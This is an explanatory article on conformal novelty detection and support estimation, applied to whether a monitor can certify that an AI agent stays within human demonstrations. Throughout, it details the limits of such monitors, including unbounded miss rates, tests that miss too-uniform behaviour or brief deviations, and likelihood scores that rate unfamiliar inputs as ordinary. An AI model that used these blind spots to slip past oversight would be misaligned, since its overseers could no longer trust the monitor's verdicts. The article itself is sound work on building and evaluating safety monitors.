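# Conformal novelty detection and whether an AI agent has stayed within human demonstrations

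## The conformal novelty test and what it guarantees

Conformal novelty detection is a statistical method for flagging new examples that look unusual compared with a collection of reference examples. It comes with a mathematical limit on how often it flags an example by mistake. The limit holds for collections of any size and doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution. The method can be used in fraud detection, medical diagnosis and machinery monitoring. It can also be applied to an AI system, with recordings of people performing a task as the reference examples and an action the system proposes to take as the new example. Whether the test can then certify that the system has stayed within the range of behaviour people demonstrated depends on what the mathematical limit covers.

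An AI agent's policy is the rule, usually random, that it uses to pick an action in a given situation. A robot's controller is a policy, and so is a language model choosing its next words. A rollout is one complete run of a policy at a task. The demonstration set contains the situations that human demonstrators met and the actions they took. The test can compare pairs of a situation and an action, whole rollouts or pieces of text, as long as the human examples and the agent's examples are of the same kind.

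Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the underlying theory, conformal prediction, in the 1990s to put a set of values around a model's prediction that would contain the truth with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) traces related ideas back to 1941. *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2010) applied the theory to ship movements. Its general algorithm, the Conformal Anomaly Detector, compares each new track with all the earlier ones and flags it if too few of them look at least as strange.

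### Scores, and two piles of demonstrations

The test starts from a novelty score, a number computed for each example that is higher for more unusual ones. Almost any score can be used. It might be the distance from a proposed action to the nearest demonstrated one, or it might be high when a model trained on the demonstrations gives the action a low probability. Such scores rank examples but don't determine how high a score must be to count as novel. A distance of three centimetres, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the demonstrators' own movements are. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) reports that people usually pick a threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot, and cannot say in advance how often it will flag something normal.

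An engineer splits the demonstrations into a training set, used to build the score, and a calibration set of size n, used only to set the alarm threshold. The sets must be separate because a score tends to rate the examples it was built from as more ordinary than new ones. Nearest-neighbour distance is the extreme case. Every training demonstration is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold based on the training set would be zero, and almost any new action, including a human's, would set off the alarm. After training, the engineer must apply the same fixed scoring rule to the calibration examples and the new one. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a Python library for anomaly detection, do not compute their scores with a fixed function, so the guarantee no longer holds.

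Splitting leaves less data for fitting the score and for calibration, since no demonstration can be used for both. The alternative, full conformal prediction, adds the new example to the pool, refits the score on everything, and repeats this for each new candidate. Laxhammar and Falkman's detector works this way, scoring every example against all the others. Refitting a large neural network each time is usually infeasible, and the split version is the one in wide use.

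### The rank argument

The guarantee requires the examples, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If the scoring rule is fixed beforehand, their scores are exchangeable too.

Take the n calibration scores and the new score, and suppose for now that no two are equal. Sort all n+1 of them. Since every ordering of the examples was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks. It comes out highest with probability 1/(n+1), and among the top k with probability k/(n+1). The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a fraction:

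p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the new example itself and keeps the p-value from reaching zero. The p-value ranges from 1/(n+1), when the new score is the highest, to 1, when it is the lowest, and each multiple of 1/(n+1) in that range is equally likely. The test raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α, where α is the target false alarm rate. The probability that p ≤ α is at most α, and it equals α when α is a multiple of 1/(n+1).

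This bound still holds when scores tie. A calibration score equal to the new one counts as "at least as high", which raises the p-value and makes alarms rarer. Laxhammar and Falkman break ties with a random number, which makes the false-alarm rate exactly α.

The argument does not depend on the number of dimensions, the quality of the score or the size of n. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) derive the same formula from a permutation test, a much older method. The test computes the share of all (n+1)! orderings of the examples in which the example in last place scores at least as high as the new one did. Each example is last in n! of the orderings, so the share simplifies to the fraction above.

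### An example with 99 demonstrations

Suppose a robot arm loads a dishwasher, the calibration set holds 99 human demonstrations, and the operators accept a false alarm rate of α = 0.05. Each score is the distance in centimetres to the closest training demonstration. The new action brings the number of scores to 100, and 95% of 100 is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest calibration score, which leaves four calibration demonstrations above it. Say the threshold is 3.1 cm.

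A new action at 3.4 cm lies above the threshold, so at most four calibration scores equal or exceed it. Its p-value is therefore at most (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05, and the test raises an alarm. An action at 3.0 cm has at least five calibration scores above it, so its p-value is at least 0.06 and the test raises no alarm.

| Where the new score falls | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | Alarm |
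|---|---|---|---|
| Above all 99 | 0 | 0.01 | yes |
| Between the 95th and 96th smallest | 4 | 0.05 | yes |
| Between the 94th and 95th smallest | 5 | 0.06 | no |
| Below all 99 | 99 | 1.00 | no |

The test guarantees only that a further human demonstration, from the same people doing the same job, has a 5% probability of ranking in the top five places out of 100.

The p-value depends only on how an action's novelty score ranks against the calibration scores. An arm that throws a plate across the kitchen and an arm that moves a millimetre further from the training data than the oddest calibration demonstration both get 0.01. A p-value of 0.03 also does not mean there is a 3% chance that the action was human. Laxhammar and Falkman's *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* describes the p-value as the probability of a false alarm, but that description fits the level α, which is fixed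 in advance, better than the p-value computed for a particular action.

### The hypothesis under test

The null hypothesis is that the new example comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) state it this way in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, with the calibration examples drawn independently from that distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues prefer to state the null as the exchangeability of all n+1 examples, which is more general. An alarm is then evidence that the examples are not exchangeable, whatever the cause. If the demonstrators worked in daylight and the robot works under a lamp, the alarm may go off even though the robot has done nothing a person would not do.

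Exchangeability holds if someone shuffles an archive of 100 demonstrations, takes 99 for calibration and treats the last as new. Every order is equally likely, which is enough for exchangeability even though the draws are not independent, since no demonstration can be drawn twice. Exchangeability fails for the temperature series in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), where neighbouring readings resemble each other and later ones come from periods absent from the forecasting model's training data. The intervals were meant to contain the true temperature 90% of the time, but with a threshold computed from all past scores they did so less often, even before the abrupt change in the data. Successive moments of one robot rollout resemble each other in much the same way as neighbouring temperature readings.

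Exchangeability is even harder to satisfy for an AI agent. Its actions are exchangeable with its demonstrators' only if it acts as they would, in the same mix of situations and with the same frequencies. An engineer training an imitator hopes to meet that condition but cannot assume it at the outset. The 5% alarm rate therefore applies to another human demonstration, while the agent's own rate could be anything.

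Suppose human drivers leave an average gap of 1.5 m when they pass a cyclist. The score is how far a gap departs from that average, and the test flags scores above 0.35 m. It never flags an agent that leaves exactly 1.5 m every time, although no group of people drives so uniformly and the agent's distribution plainly differs from theirs. It flags every pass by an agent that always leaves 1.9 m, although that agent gives cyclists more room and a few careful drivers in the demonstration set did the same. The null hypothesis is false for both agents, but the test detects only the second.

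The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets and new examples. A particular calibration set may give a threshold somewhat too low or too high. The average also runs over situations. If a tenth of all driving happens at night, a false alarm rate of 50% at night and zero by day still averages to 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the standard remedy, which is to compute a separate threshold for each group of situations from that group's calibration examples alone. This works for a handful of groups with plenty of demonstrations in each, but not for every individual situation. Tibshirani and colleagues derive from classical testing theory that a method valid for all distributions can control its error rate at each individual point only by accepting a set of answers too large to be useful.

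### False alarms and misses

The test can flag an example that comes from the demonstrators' distribution (a false alarm) or pass one that does not (a miss). Its power is one minus the miss rate. The rank argument bounds the false alarm rate by α, but it does not bound the miss rate, because it assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the rest, and a novel example violates that assumption. How a novel example's score ranks among the others depends on the score function and the kind of novelty, neither of which appears in the proof.

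Angelopoulos and Bates applied the test to comments from Wikipedia talk pages, using a pretrained model's toxicity rating as the novelty score. They calibrated on harmless comments with α = 0.10, which limits the false-alarm rate to 10% and can be set without seeing any toxic comments. The filter caught 70% of the toxic comments, a measured result that holds for that model and dataset.

It was possible to measure how many toxic comments the test missed only because the dataset already labelled them. A calibration set of demonstrations contains no novel actions, so it cannot be used to estimate how many the test would miss. Someone has to supply examples of novel actions, and the resulting estimate applies only to actions of that kind. For an agent in open-ended use, the novel actions that matter most may be ones nobody thought to collect.

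An action that raises no alarm may still be novel. The lack of an alarm at most makes this somewhat less likely, by an amount that depends on the test's power, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are novel and 900 are what the demonstrators would have done, and the false alarm rate is 10%. About 810 of the ordinary actions pass. If the test has the comment filter's power of 70%, about 30 novel actions also pass, and they make up 3.6% of all the actions that pass. If the power is only 10%, about 90 novel actions pass, and they make up 10%, the same share as before testing.

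A valid test can have power no higher than its false alarm rate. If the score is a random number that ignores the action, the scores are exchangeable and the guarantee holds, but the test flags 5% of human actions and 5% of everything else. If the score is constant, every comparison is a tie, every p-value equals 1, and the test never flags anything. If the score rates novel actions as more ordinary than human ones, the power drops below α. All three tests are valid, and Hennhöfer and colleagues make the general point that a weak scoring rule can still yield valid but uninformative p-values.

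Less contrived scores can also miss anomalies. Laxhammar and Falkman discuss a vessel whose route matches the traffic overall but strays from the lane at the start. A score that compares whole tracks misses the deviation because ordinary ships in emptier water lie further apart than the vessel strayed. They propose sliding a window along the track, comparing each stretch with the density of traffic around it, and keeping the highest score. Both scores have the same false alarm guarantee, but only the windowed score catches the straying vessel. An agent that behaves normally for an hour and oddly for a minute presents the same difficulty.

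For any situation, the actions that would raise no alarm form a set. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods valid for exchangeable data, this set is smallest on average when each action's score is the inverse of its probability density given the situation. Actions the demonstrators seldom take in that situation therefore score high. The density is unknown, so a trained model has to estimate it. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how rare an action is among the demonstrators. Whether they would ever take it depends on the support of their distribution, the smallest closed set that has probability one, and no finite number of demonstrations can settle that without further assumptions.

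## Covering demonstrations with balls: the 1980 support estimate of Devroye and Wise

Luc Devroye and Gary Wise, in *Detection of abnormal behavior via nonparametric estimation of the support* (1980), estimated the support by drawing a ball of radius r around each observation. They treated anything outside all the balls as abnormal. For an AI agent, each observation would be a demonstration written as d numbers, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the commands to its motors. An action passes if it lies within distance r of at least one demonstration.

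The novelty score is the same as in the dishwasher example, but Devroye and Wise shrank the threshold, which is the radius of the balls, as observations accumulated, so that the union of the balls would eventually match the support. They did not choose it to give a set false alarm rate. In *Asymptotic Normality in Density Support Estimation* (2009), Biau, Cadre and colleagues count the rule's simplicity as a major advantage over rival methods, which often need heavy computation.

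### How fast the balls may shrink

Let n be the number of demonstrations with a ball around them. The estimate is consistent if r shrinks to zero while n·r^d grows without limit, meaning that the total volume of its mistakes tends to zero. These mistakes are the parts of the support that no ball covers and the covered space outside the support. Cuevas and Fraiman (1997), in *A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation*, call the result universal because it holds for a support of any shape.

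The radius must go to zero because a union of balls with a fixed radius r converges to the support plus a border of width r. With r fixed at 3 cm, the rule would accept actions up to 3 cm beyond anything a person would do, however many demonstrations it had. The other condition makes the gaps between balls within the support disappear as demonstrations accumulate. If f(x) is the probability density at an action x, about n·f(x)·ω·r^d demonstrations fall within r of x, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−n·f(x)·ω·r^d), so n·r^d must grow without bound for that chance to go to zero.

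The balls can therefore shrink only slowly as the demonstration set grows. Halving the radius while keeping the same number of demonstrations in each ball requires 2^d times as many demonstrations, which is 4 times as many in 2 dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. The schedule r = n^(−1/(2d)) meets both conditions, since n·r^d equals the square root of n. In 20 dimensions, this schedule gives a radius of 0.71 for a million demonstrations and reaches 0.1 only at 10^40 demonstrations.

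### The cost of dimension

Suppose the demonstrators use the whole unit cube, so that every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2)·r^d / Γ(1 + d/2), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The cube has volume 1, so the number of balls needed to cover it is at least 1 divided by the volume of one ball.

| Dimensions | Volume of a ball of radius 0.1 | Fewest balls that could cover the cube |
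|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 5 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 19,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 4 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻²² | about 4 × 10²¹ |

The true numbers are higher because balls overlap and stick out of the cube, and because demonstrations land at random instead of where they would cover the most space.

A larger radius reduces the number of balls needed but makes the test less sensitive. A million balls can cover the cube in 20 dimensions only if their radius is at least 0.60. With a million demonstrations spread over the cube, some lie almost on its faces, so the rule would accept an action that took one joint beyond its demonstrated range by more than half the width of that range.

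### The convex hull and Efron's identity

The convex hull of the demonstrations is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. It has no radius to choose, and a result that Bradley Efron published in 1965 gives the chance that a new demonstration falls outside it. Write V for the number of vertices, the demonstrations at the corners of the hull. Then

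(expected V for n demonstrations) / n = chance that a new demonstration falls outside the hull of n − 1 others

*Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal support* (2013) gives the proof, which leaves out one demonstration at a time. A demonstration is a vertex exactly when it lies outside the hull of the other n − 1. By symmetry, the chance of this is the same for each of the n demonstrations and for a new point tested against n − 1 demonstrations. The conformal p-value relies on the same kind of symmetry. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) extends the identity to the chance that several further points all fall inside the hull. *Efron type identities for stopping sets and Poisson hulls* (Last and Molchanov, 2026) proves versions for other kinds of hull.

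Efron's identity concerns averages over many samples, but an engineer has only one. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, show that V/n also estimates the probability of falling outside the hull of that one sample, with a mean squared error of at most (6d + 7)/n for any distribution. In their example, 100 random points in a rectangle of area 8 have a hull with 15 vertices and an area of 7.266, so V/n estimates the probability at 15%, while the true value is 9.2%. The bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 5 percentage points with 7,600 demonstrations in 2 dimensions and 50,800 in 20. This number grows far more slowly with dimension than the number needed to cover a cube.

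If we put a ball of radius r, fixed in advance, around each demonstration, the false alarm rate is the chance that the next demonstration falls outside all the balls. We can estimate it by the share of demonstrations that are isolated, meaning that no other demonstration lies within r. Applying the general theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues to balls gives this estimate a mean squared error of at most 5/(n − 2) in any number of dimensions. If 50 of 1,000 demonstrations are isolated, the estimated false alarm rate is 5%, with a typical error of at most about 7 percentage points. The theorem requires independent draws, and successive frames of one recording are not independent. They lie close together, so almost none would be isolated and the estimate would be too low.

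In two dimensions, the hull's coverage improves quickly as points are added. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) shows that when n points are drawn uniformly from a disk, the expected area outside their hull is of order n^(−2/3), so going from 1,000 points to a million cuts the false alarm rate about a hundredfold.

With more dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the hull. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) represented each ImageNet photograph by the 512 numbers that a trained image-recognition network computes for it. They then kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers, chosen at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs, but the share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Test and training photographs come from the same collection,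 so a hull rule using 30 numbers would raise a false alarm on 99% of ordinary pictures. The rule would be useless even though Efron's identity would predict that rate accurately.

For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a theorem of Bárány and Füredi gives the sample size, roughly 2^(d/2), up to which every point in the sample is likely to be a vertex of the hull. Efron's identity then implies that below that size a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite the theorem as giving the size beyond which new points fall inside, but a larger sample does not ensure that they do.

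Points outside the hull may still be fairly close to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at about 27% of the hull's diameter. The hull can also include too much. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average of the two paths hits the obstacle but still lies inside the hull. Small balls around the demonstrated paths would exclude this average path.

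### Why no test can settle a single action

The demonstrations are n independent draws from an unknown distribution P. An engineer wants to test whether one fixed action x in one situation, such as a grip of exactly 12.4 newtons on a particular plate, lies outside the support of P. No test can have useful power if it must keep the probability of wrongly declaring x outside the support to at most 5% for every P.

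To prove this, take any P whose support does not contain x. Let P′ be the distribution that draws from P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces x. The support of P′ contains x however small ε is. A sample of n draws from P′ includes one of these added copies of x with probability at most nε, and without them it is distributed exactly like a sample from P. The probability of any test result therefore differs between P and P′ by at most nε. Under P′ the test returns "outside" at most 5% of the time, so under P it does so with probability at most 5% + nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability is at most 5%, which means the test's power is no higher than its allowed rate of false alarms. With 10,000 demonstrations and ε at one in a billion, the two probabilities differ by at most one in 100,000. Spreading the extra mass over a tiny ball around x gives the same result.

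Certifying that x is inside the support fails for the opposite reason, provided x has no probability mass of its own. Suppose a test wrongly classifies x as inside at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution. Take a P whose support contains x, and let q be the probability of a small ball around x. Let P″ be the distribution of draws from P that land outside the ball, so its support does not contain x. All n draws from P miss the ball with probability at least 1 − nq, and in that case they are distributed exactly like draws from P″. The test therefore classifies x as inside under P with probability at most 5% + nq. Since q goes to zero as the ball shrinks, that probability is again at most 5%.

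The ball estimate is still consistent, since for each distribution the volume of its mistakes eventually becomes small. But the number of demonstrations this takes depends on the distribution and has no upper limit, so an engineer with 10,000 demonstrations cannot know whether that is enough. The conformal guarantee avoids this problem because it concerns the next randomly drawn demonstration, which an extra probability mass of one in a billion almost never affects.

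### Exact matches among discrete actions

Some actions come from a list, such as keys on a keyboard or legal moves in a board game. An action from such a list belongs to the support exactly when it has positive probability. If the records are accurate, a test that declares an action "inside" only after finding an exact match among the demonstrations never does so wrongly. Its power depends on how common the action is. An action that demonstrators take once in 1,000 times appears at least once in 3,000 independent demonstrations with probability 95%.

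The absence of a match can show that an action is rare, because an action with probability above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of never appearing in n demonstrations. It still cannot prove that the action is outside the support, since the action could have a positive probability too small for it to be likely to appear.

An engineer can also estimate the combined probability of all actions missing from the archive with the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of actions seen exactly once by n, the total number of recorded actions. Chatterjee and colleagues bound its mean squared error by 5/(n − 2) and credit Herbert Robbins with a sharper bound of 1/n. If 200 of 10,000 recorded actions occur only once, about 2% of further human actions will be new to the archive, with a typical error of at most one percentage point by Robbins's bound. A monitor that flagged every action missing from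 the archive would therefore raise false alarms on about 2% of human actions.

A demonstration has to match the agent's situation as well as its action, so even when there are few possible actions, a combination such as "brake, given this camera image" may never occur twice. Long passages of text are discrete, but nearly every one in an archive occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next passage is new would be close to 100%.

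### Assumptions that restore a guarantee, and their rates

For continuous actions, a guarantee requires a limit on how thinly the demonstrators' probability can spread. Suppose every ball of radius r around a point of the support has probability at least a·r^k, for known positive numbers a and k. The chance that n demonstrations all miss such a ball is at most e^(−a·n·r^k), which is just under 5% when a·n·r^k = 3. With that radius, the Devroye–Wise rule flags any fixed action in the support with probability at most 5%. It always flags an action more than r away from the support, because no demonstration is within r of it. It may or may not flag an action outside the support but within r of it. For a = 1 and 1,000 demonstrations, r is 0.055 when k = 2 and 0.75 when k = 20.

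This condition holds with k = d if the density stays above a positive constant everywhere on the support and the support is "standard", which Cuevas and Fraiman define to mean that any small ball centred in the support has at least a fixed fraction δ of its volume inside the support. This excludes shapes with ever sharper spikes. Covering every point of the support at once takes a slightly larger radius, of order (ln n / n)^(1/d). Biau and colleagues report that this radius gives the ball estimate its fastest rate in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of either set to the other set. Cuevas and Fraiman prove that the ball estimate cannot converge faster. Even when the data are uniformly distributed, the widest gap between n random points is of that order, and the balls have to cover it.

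Estimates can converge faster when the boundary is smooth. *A fully data-driven method for estimating the shape of a point cloud* (2014) studies the r-convex hull, which is what remains of space after removing every ball of radius r that contains no observation. Unlike the convex hull, it can follow inward curves and holes. For evenly spread data and a smooth boundary, its error is of order (ln n / n)^(2/(d+1)), the same rate the convex hull achieves on convex sets.

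Support estimates converge more slowly where demonstrators rarely go. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) analyses an estimate built from polynomials, for supports with a boundary smooth enough that a ball of fixed size can roll along both sides of it. The error shrinks at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to n^(−1/(d+2s+2)), where s measures how quickly the density falls away near the boundary and s = 0 means the density stays above a floor. These rates are not the best possible, but low density slows convergence in general. Cuevas and Fraiman explain that samples underrepresent wide regions of low probability.

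Covering with balls works much better when the data have low intrinsic dimension. If the demonstrations spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space, as they might when a few underlying choices determine all of a robot's joint angles, k replaces d in the rate for balls, even if the engineer does not know the surface. The convex hull does not get this benefit when the surface is curved, because the hull depends on the smallest flat subspace containing the data. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that even data on a one-dimensional curve needed exponentially many points if the curve bent through many dimensions.

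| Assumption | Estimate | Order of the error | Factor of extra data to halve it, d = 2 | Same factor, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density above a floor, standard support | Balls | (ln n / n)^(1/d) | 4 | about 1 million |
| Even spread, smooth boundary | r-convex hull | (ln n / n)^(2/(d+1)) | 2.8 | about 1,400 |
| Density falling to zero at a smooth boundary, s = 1 | Polynomials | close to n^(−1/(d+4)) | 64 | about 17 million |
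| Even spread over a surface with k = 2 | Balls | (ln n / n)^(1/2) | 4 | 4 |

The factors in the table ignore the logarithms.

We cannot confirm these assumptions from the demonstrations. Adding a small amount of probability spread thinly over a new region violates the floor on the density but, by the argument above, almost never shows in the sample. *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023) explains that underestimating the constant δ slows convergence, and δ is hard to estimate from data. Devroye and Lugosi, in *Almost Sure Testability of Classes of Densities*, prove that no procedure can decide whether a density is continuous while making only finitely many errors as data accumulate, although such procedures exist for some other properties, such as having a single peak. A floor on the density is also doubtful for human behaviour, since people make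 some emergency manoeuvres very rarely.

### The support and the region that holds 95%

Belonging to the support is different from belonging to a region that holds 95% of the probability. If drivers brake hard in one demonstration out of 1,000, hard braking is in the support but may well lie outside such a region. If the length of a movement follows a normal distribution, the support is the whole number line, so no length is novel, while the shortest interval holding 95% of the probability extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

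The probability of a region is much easier to certify than the support. Moving probability mass ε changes the probability of any region by at most ε, but it can add a new point to the support. For a region chosen in advance, the share of n fresh demonstrations that land in it estimates its probability with an error of about 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

Many regions contain 95% of the probability, and the usual choice is the smallest, called the minimum-volume set. It consists of the points where the density exceeds some level, with complications if the density has flat stretches. The set depends on the measurement scale. For example, measuring force on a logarithmic scale changes which actions lie close together, and so can change which ones the set includes, but it doesn't change which actions are in the support.

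One-class support vector machines learn such a region without estimating the density. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, fit a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside, aiming for a preset probability that a new point falls outside. The function is a weighted sum of similarities to some of the training examples, and a penalty on the size of the weights keeps the boundary simple. An engineer can reverse the sign of the function's output to get a novelty score, then use a calibration set to choose the threshold.

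The dishwasher test, with its 5% false alarm rate, also estimates a 95% region. If demonstrations are evenly spread, a ball that contains about three of them on average has a 5% chance of containing none. Adding training demonstrations shrinks the radius but leaves that average at three, while Devroye and Wise require it to grow without limit. The balls therefore still leave out about 5% of what people do, however large the archive becomes. To converge on the support, the engineer would have to lower α towards zero as demonstrations arrive, and enlarge the calibration set so that p-values can still be that small.

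## Image models that find unfamiliar pictures likely: detection in high dimensions

The smallest region that holds 95% of the demonstrators' probability consists of the actions with the highest density, so low density is a natural novelty score. For pictures and long movements, researchers usually estimate density with a deep generative model, a neural network trained to make its training examples as likely as possible. Many of these networks can also compute the likelihood of a new input, which is the probability or density the model gives it. Christopher Bishop proposed flagging inputs of low likelihood in 1994, and speakers on a conference panel were still suggesting it in 2017. In 2018, experiments on small pictures showed that this method could fail badly.

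### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of subjects such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. They then computed likelihoods for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and for pictures of house numbers from SVHN, a collection not used in training. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by 3,072. Lower values mean higher likelihood.

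The held-out photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so at these averages the model assigned a house number about 10^994 times the likelihood of a photograph of the kind it was trained on. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits per dimension, than to held-out clothing, at 2.958.

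The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd pictures did not cause the result. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. The effect did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

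Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. If the model's log-likelihood curves downwards away from the average, data closer to the average score higher. In one dimension, the expected difference in log-likelihood is about ½·c·(σ²_new − σ²_train), where c is the curvature and each σ² is a variance. Because c is negative, the difference is positive whenever the new data vary less. Consistent with this, making pictures greyer raised their likelihood, and pictures of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits.

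### A conformal threshold on the likelihood

Suppose an engineer uses bits per dimension as the novelty score, with 999 held-out CIFAR-10 photographs for calibration and α = 0.05. The threshold is the 950th smallest calibration score. By the rank argument, another CIFAR-10 photograph scores above it with probability 5%, however poor the model's likelihoods are.

House numbers mostly score lower than photographs, so they fall even further below the threshold. The published averages aren't enough to calculate exactly how many exceed it, but if both sets of scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 3.464 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 4.29. This is 3.8 standard deviations above the average house number, so the test would flag about 7 house numbers in 100,000, compared with 5 photographs in 100. An average house number would get a p-value of about 0.98.

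Flagging 5% of images at random would catch far more house numbers than this test does. Catching 95% of the house numbers would require lowering the threshold to 1.57, but the test would then also flag more than 99.9% of the photographs.

The engineer could instead flag scores unusually far from the average in either direction. After recalibration the false alarm rate is still 5%, and under the same assumptions the power rises to 58%. But an engineer who has seen only photographs has no particular reason to expect novelty at the low end of the scale.

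### Typical sets in 1,000 dimensions

One argument for flagging both extremes is that a distribution can almost never produce the points where its density is highest. Suppose a robot's movement consists of 1,000 numbers, such as 100 successive commands to each of ten motors. Each command is measured as a deviation from the demonstrators' average, scaled so that human deviations are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The density at a movement x is proportional to e^(−|x|²/2), where |x| is its distance from the average movement, so the average movement has the highest density.

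The squared distance of a human movement from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared deviations. This sum averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all human movements lie at a distance close to √1000, or 31.6. The density at the centre is e^500, or about 10^217, times the density at that distance, but a human movement comes within 20 of the centre with probability below 10^(−68). This is because the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^999, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 31.6.

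The typical set contains the points whose log-density is close to its average value, which here are the points near that shell. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that image models behave similarly, since a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number despite assigning house numbers such high likelihood. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also start from the difference between a model's typical set and its high-density region.

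The table compares two tests of a single movement in the 1,000-dimensional example, both with a false alarm rate of 5%. One flags only low density, and the other flags unusually low or high density.

| Movement | Squared distance from the average | Low-density test | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another human movement | about 1,000 | flags 5% | flags 5% |
| The exact average movement | 0 | never flags | always flags |
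| Human movements with every deviation cut by 10% | about 810 | almost never flags | flags over 99% |
| One command off by 31.6 standard deviations, the rest average | 1,000 | never flags | never flags |

The typicality test catches an agent that moves too uniformly, but the low-density test misses it, as in the cyclist example, where the agent always left a gap of exactly 1.5 m. Neither test catches a single extreme motor command, because both use only the total distance from the average.

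Nalisnick and colleagues applied their test to batches of pictures, comparing the average log-likelihood of a batch with that of the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. When the batches came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs, it flagged only about 20% of them, even with 150 pictures in each. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters, which is lower than its 5% false alarm rate on batches of clothing. A robot monitor could treat the successive actions of a rollout as a batch, but the test assumes independent examples, and successive actions depend on one another.

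The test also relies on the model's typical set resembling the data's true typical set. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* reported in 2020 that the two sets often overlapped little on synthetic data. It proposes accepting only inputs that are typical for each of several trained models.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The typical set therefore leaves out the sequence of 100 heads, although it is about 847 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of those sequences with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so small size and high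 probability can't explain why 100 heads should count as novel. An engineer needs another reason, such as suspecting that an unnaturally regular movement means a stuck controller.

### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density is a poor guide to novelty, because it depends on how we write the data down. If an invertible function f converts x to new coordinates, the density becomes

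p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x.

Suppose the demonstrators' arm speeds have density 2 at 0.1 metres per second and density 1 at 0.5, so the slower speed looks more ordinary. If we record the same movements in seconds per metre, the two speeds become 10 and 2. This conversion multiplies each density by the squared speed, giving 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for the slower movement and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 for the faster one. The faster movement now looks more ordinary.

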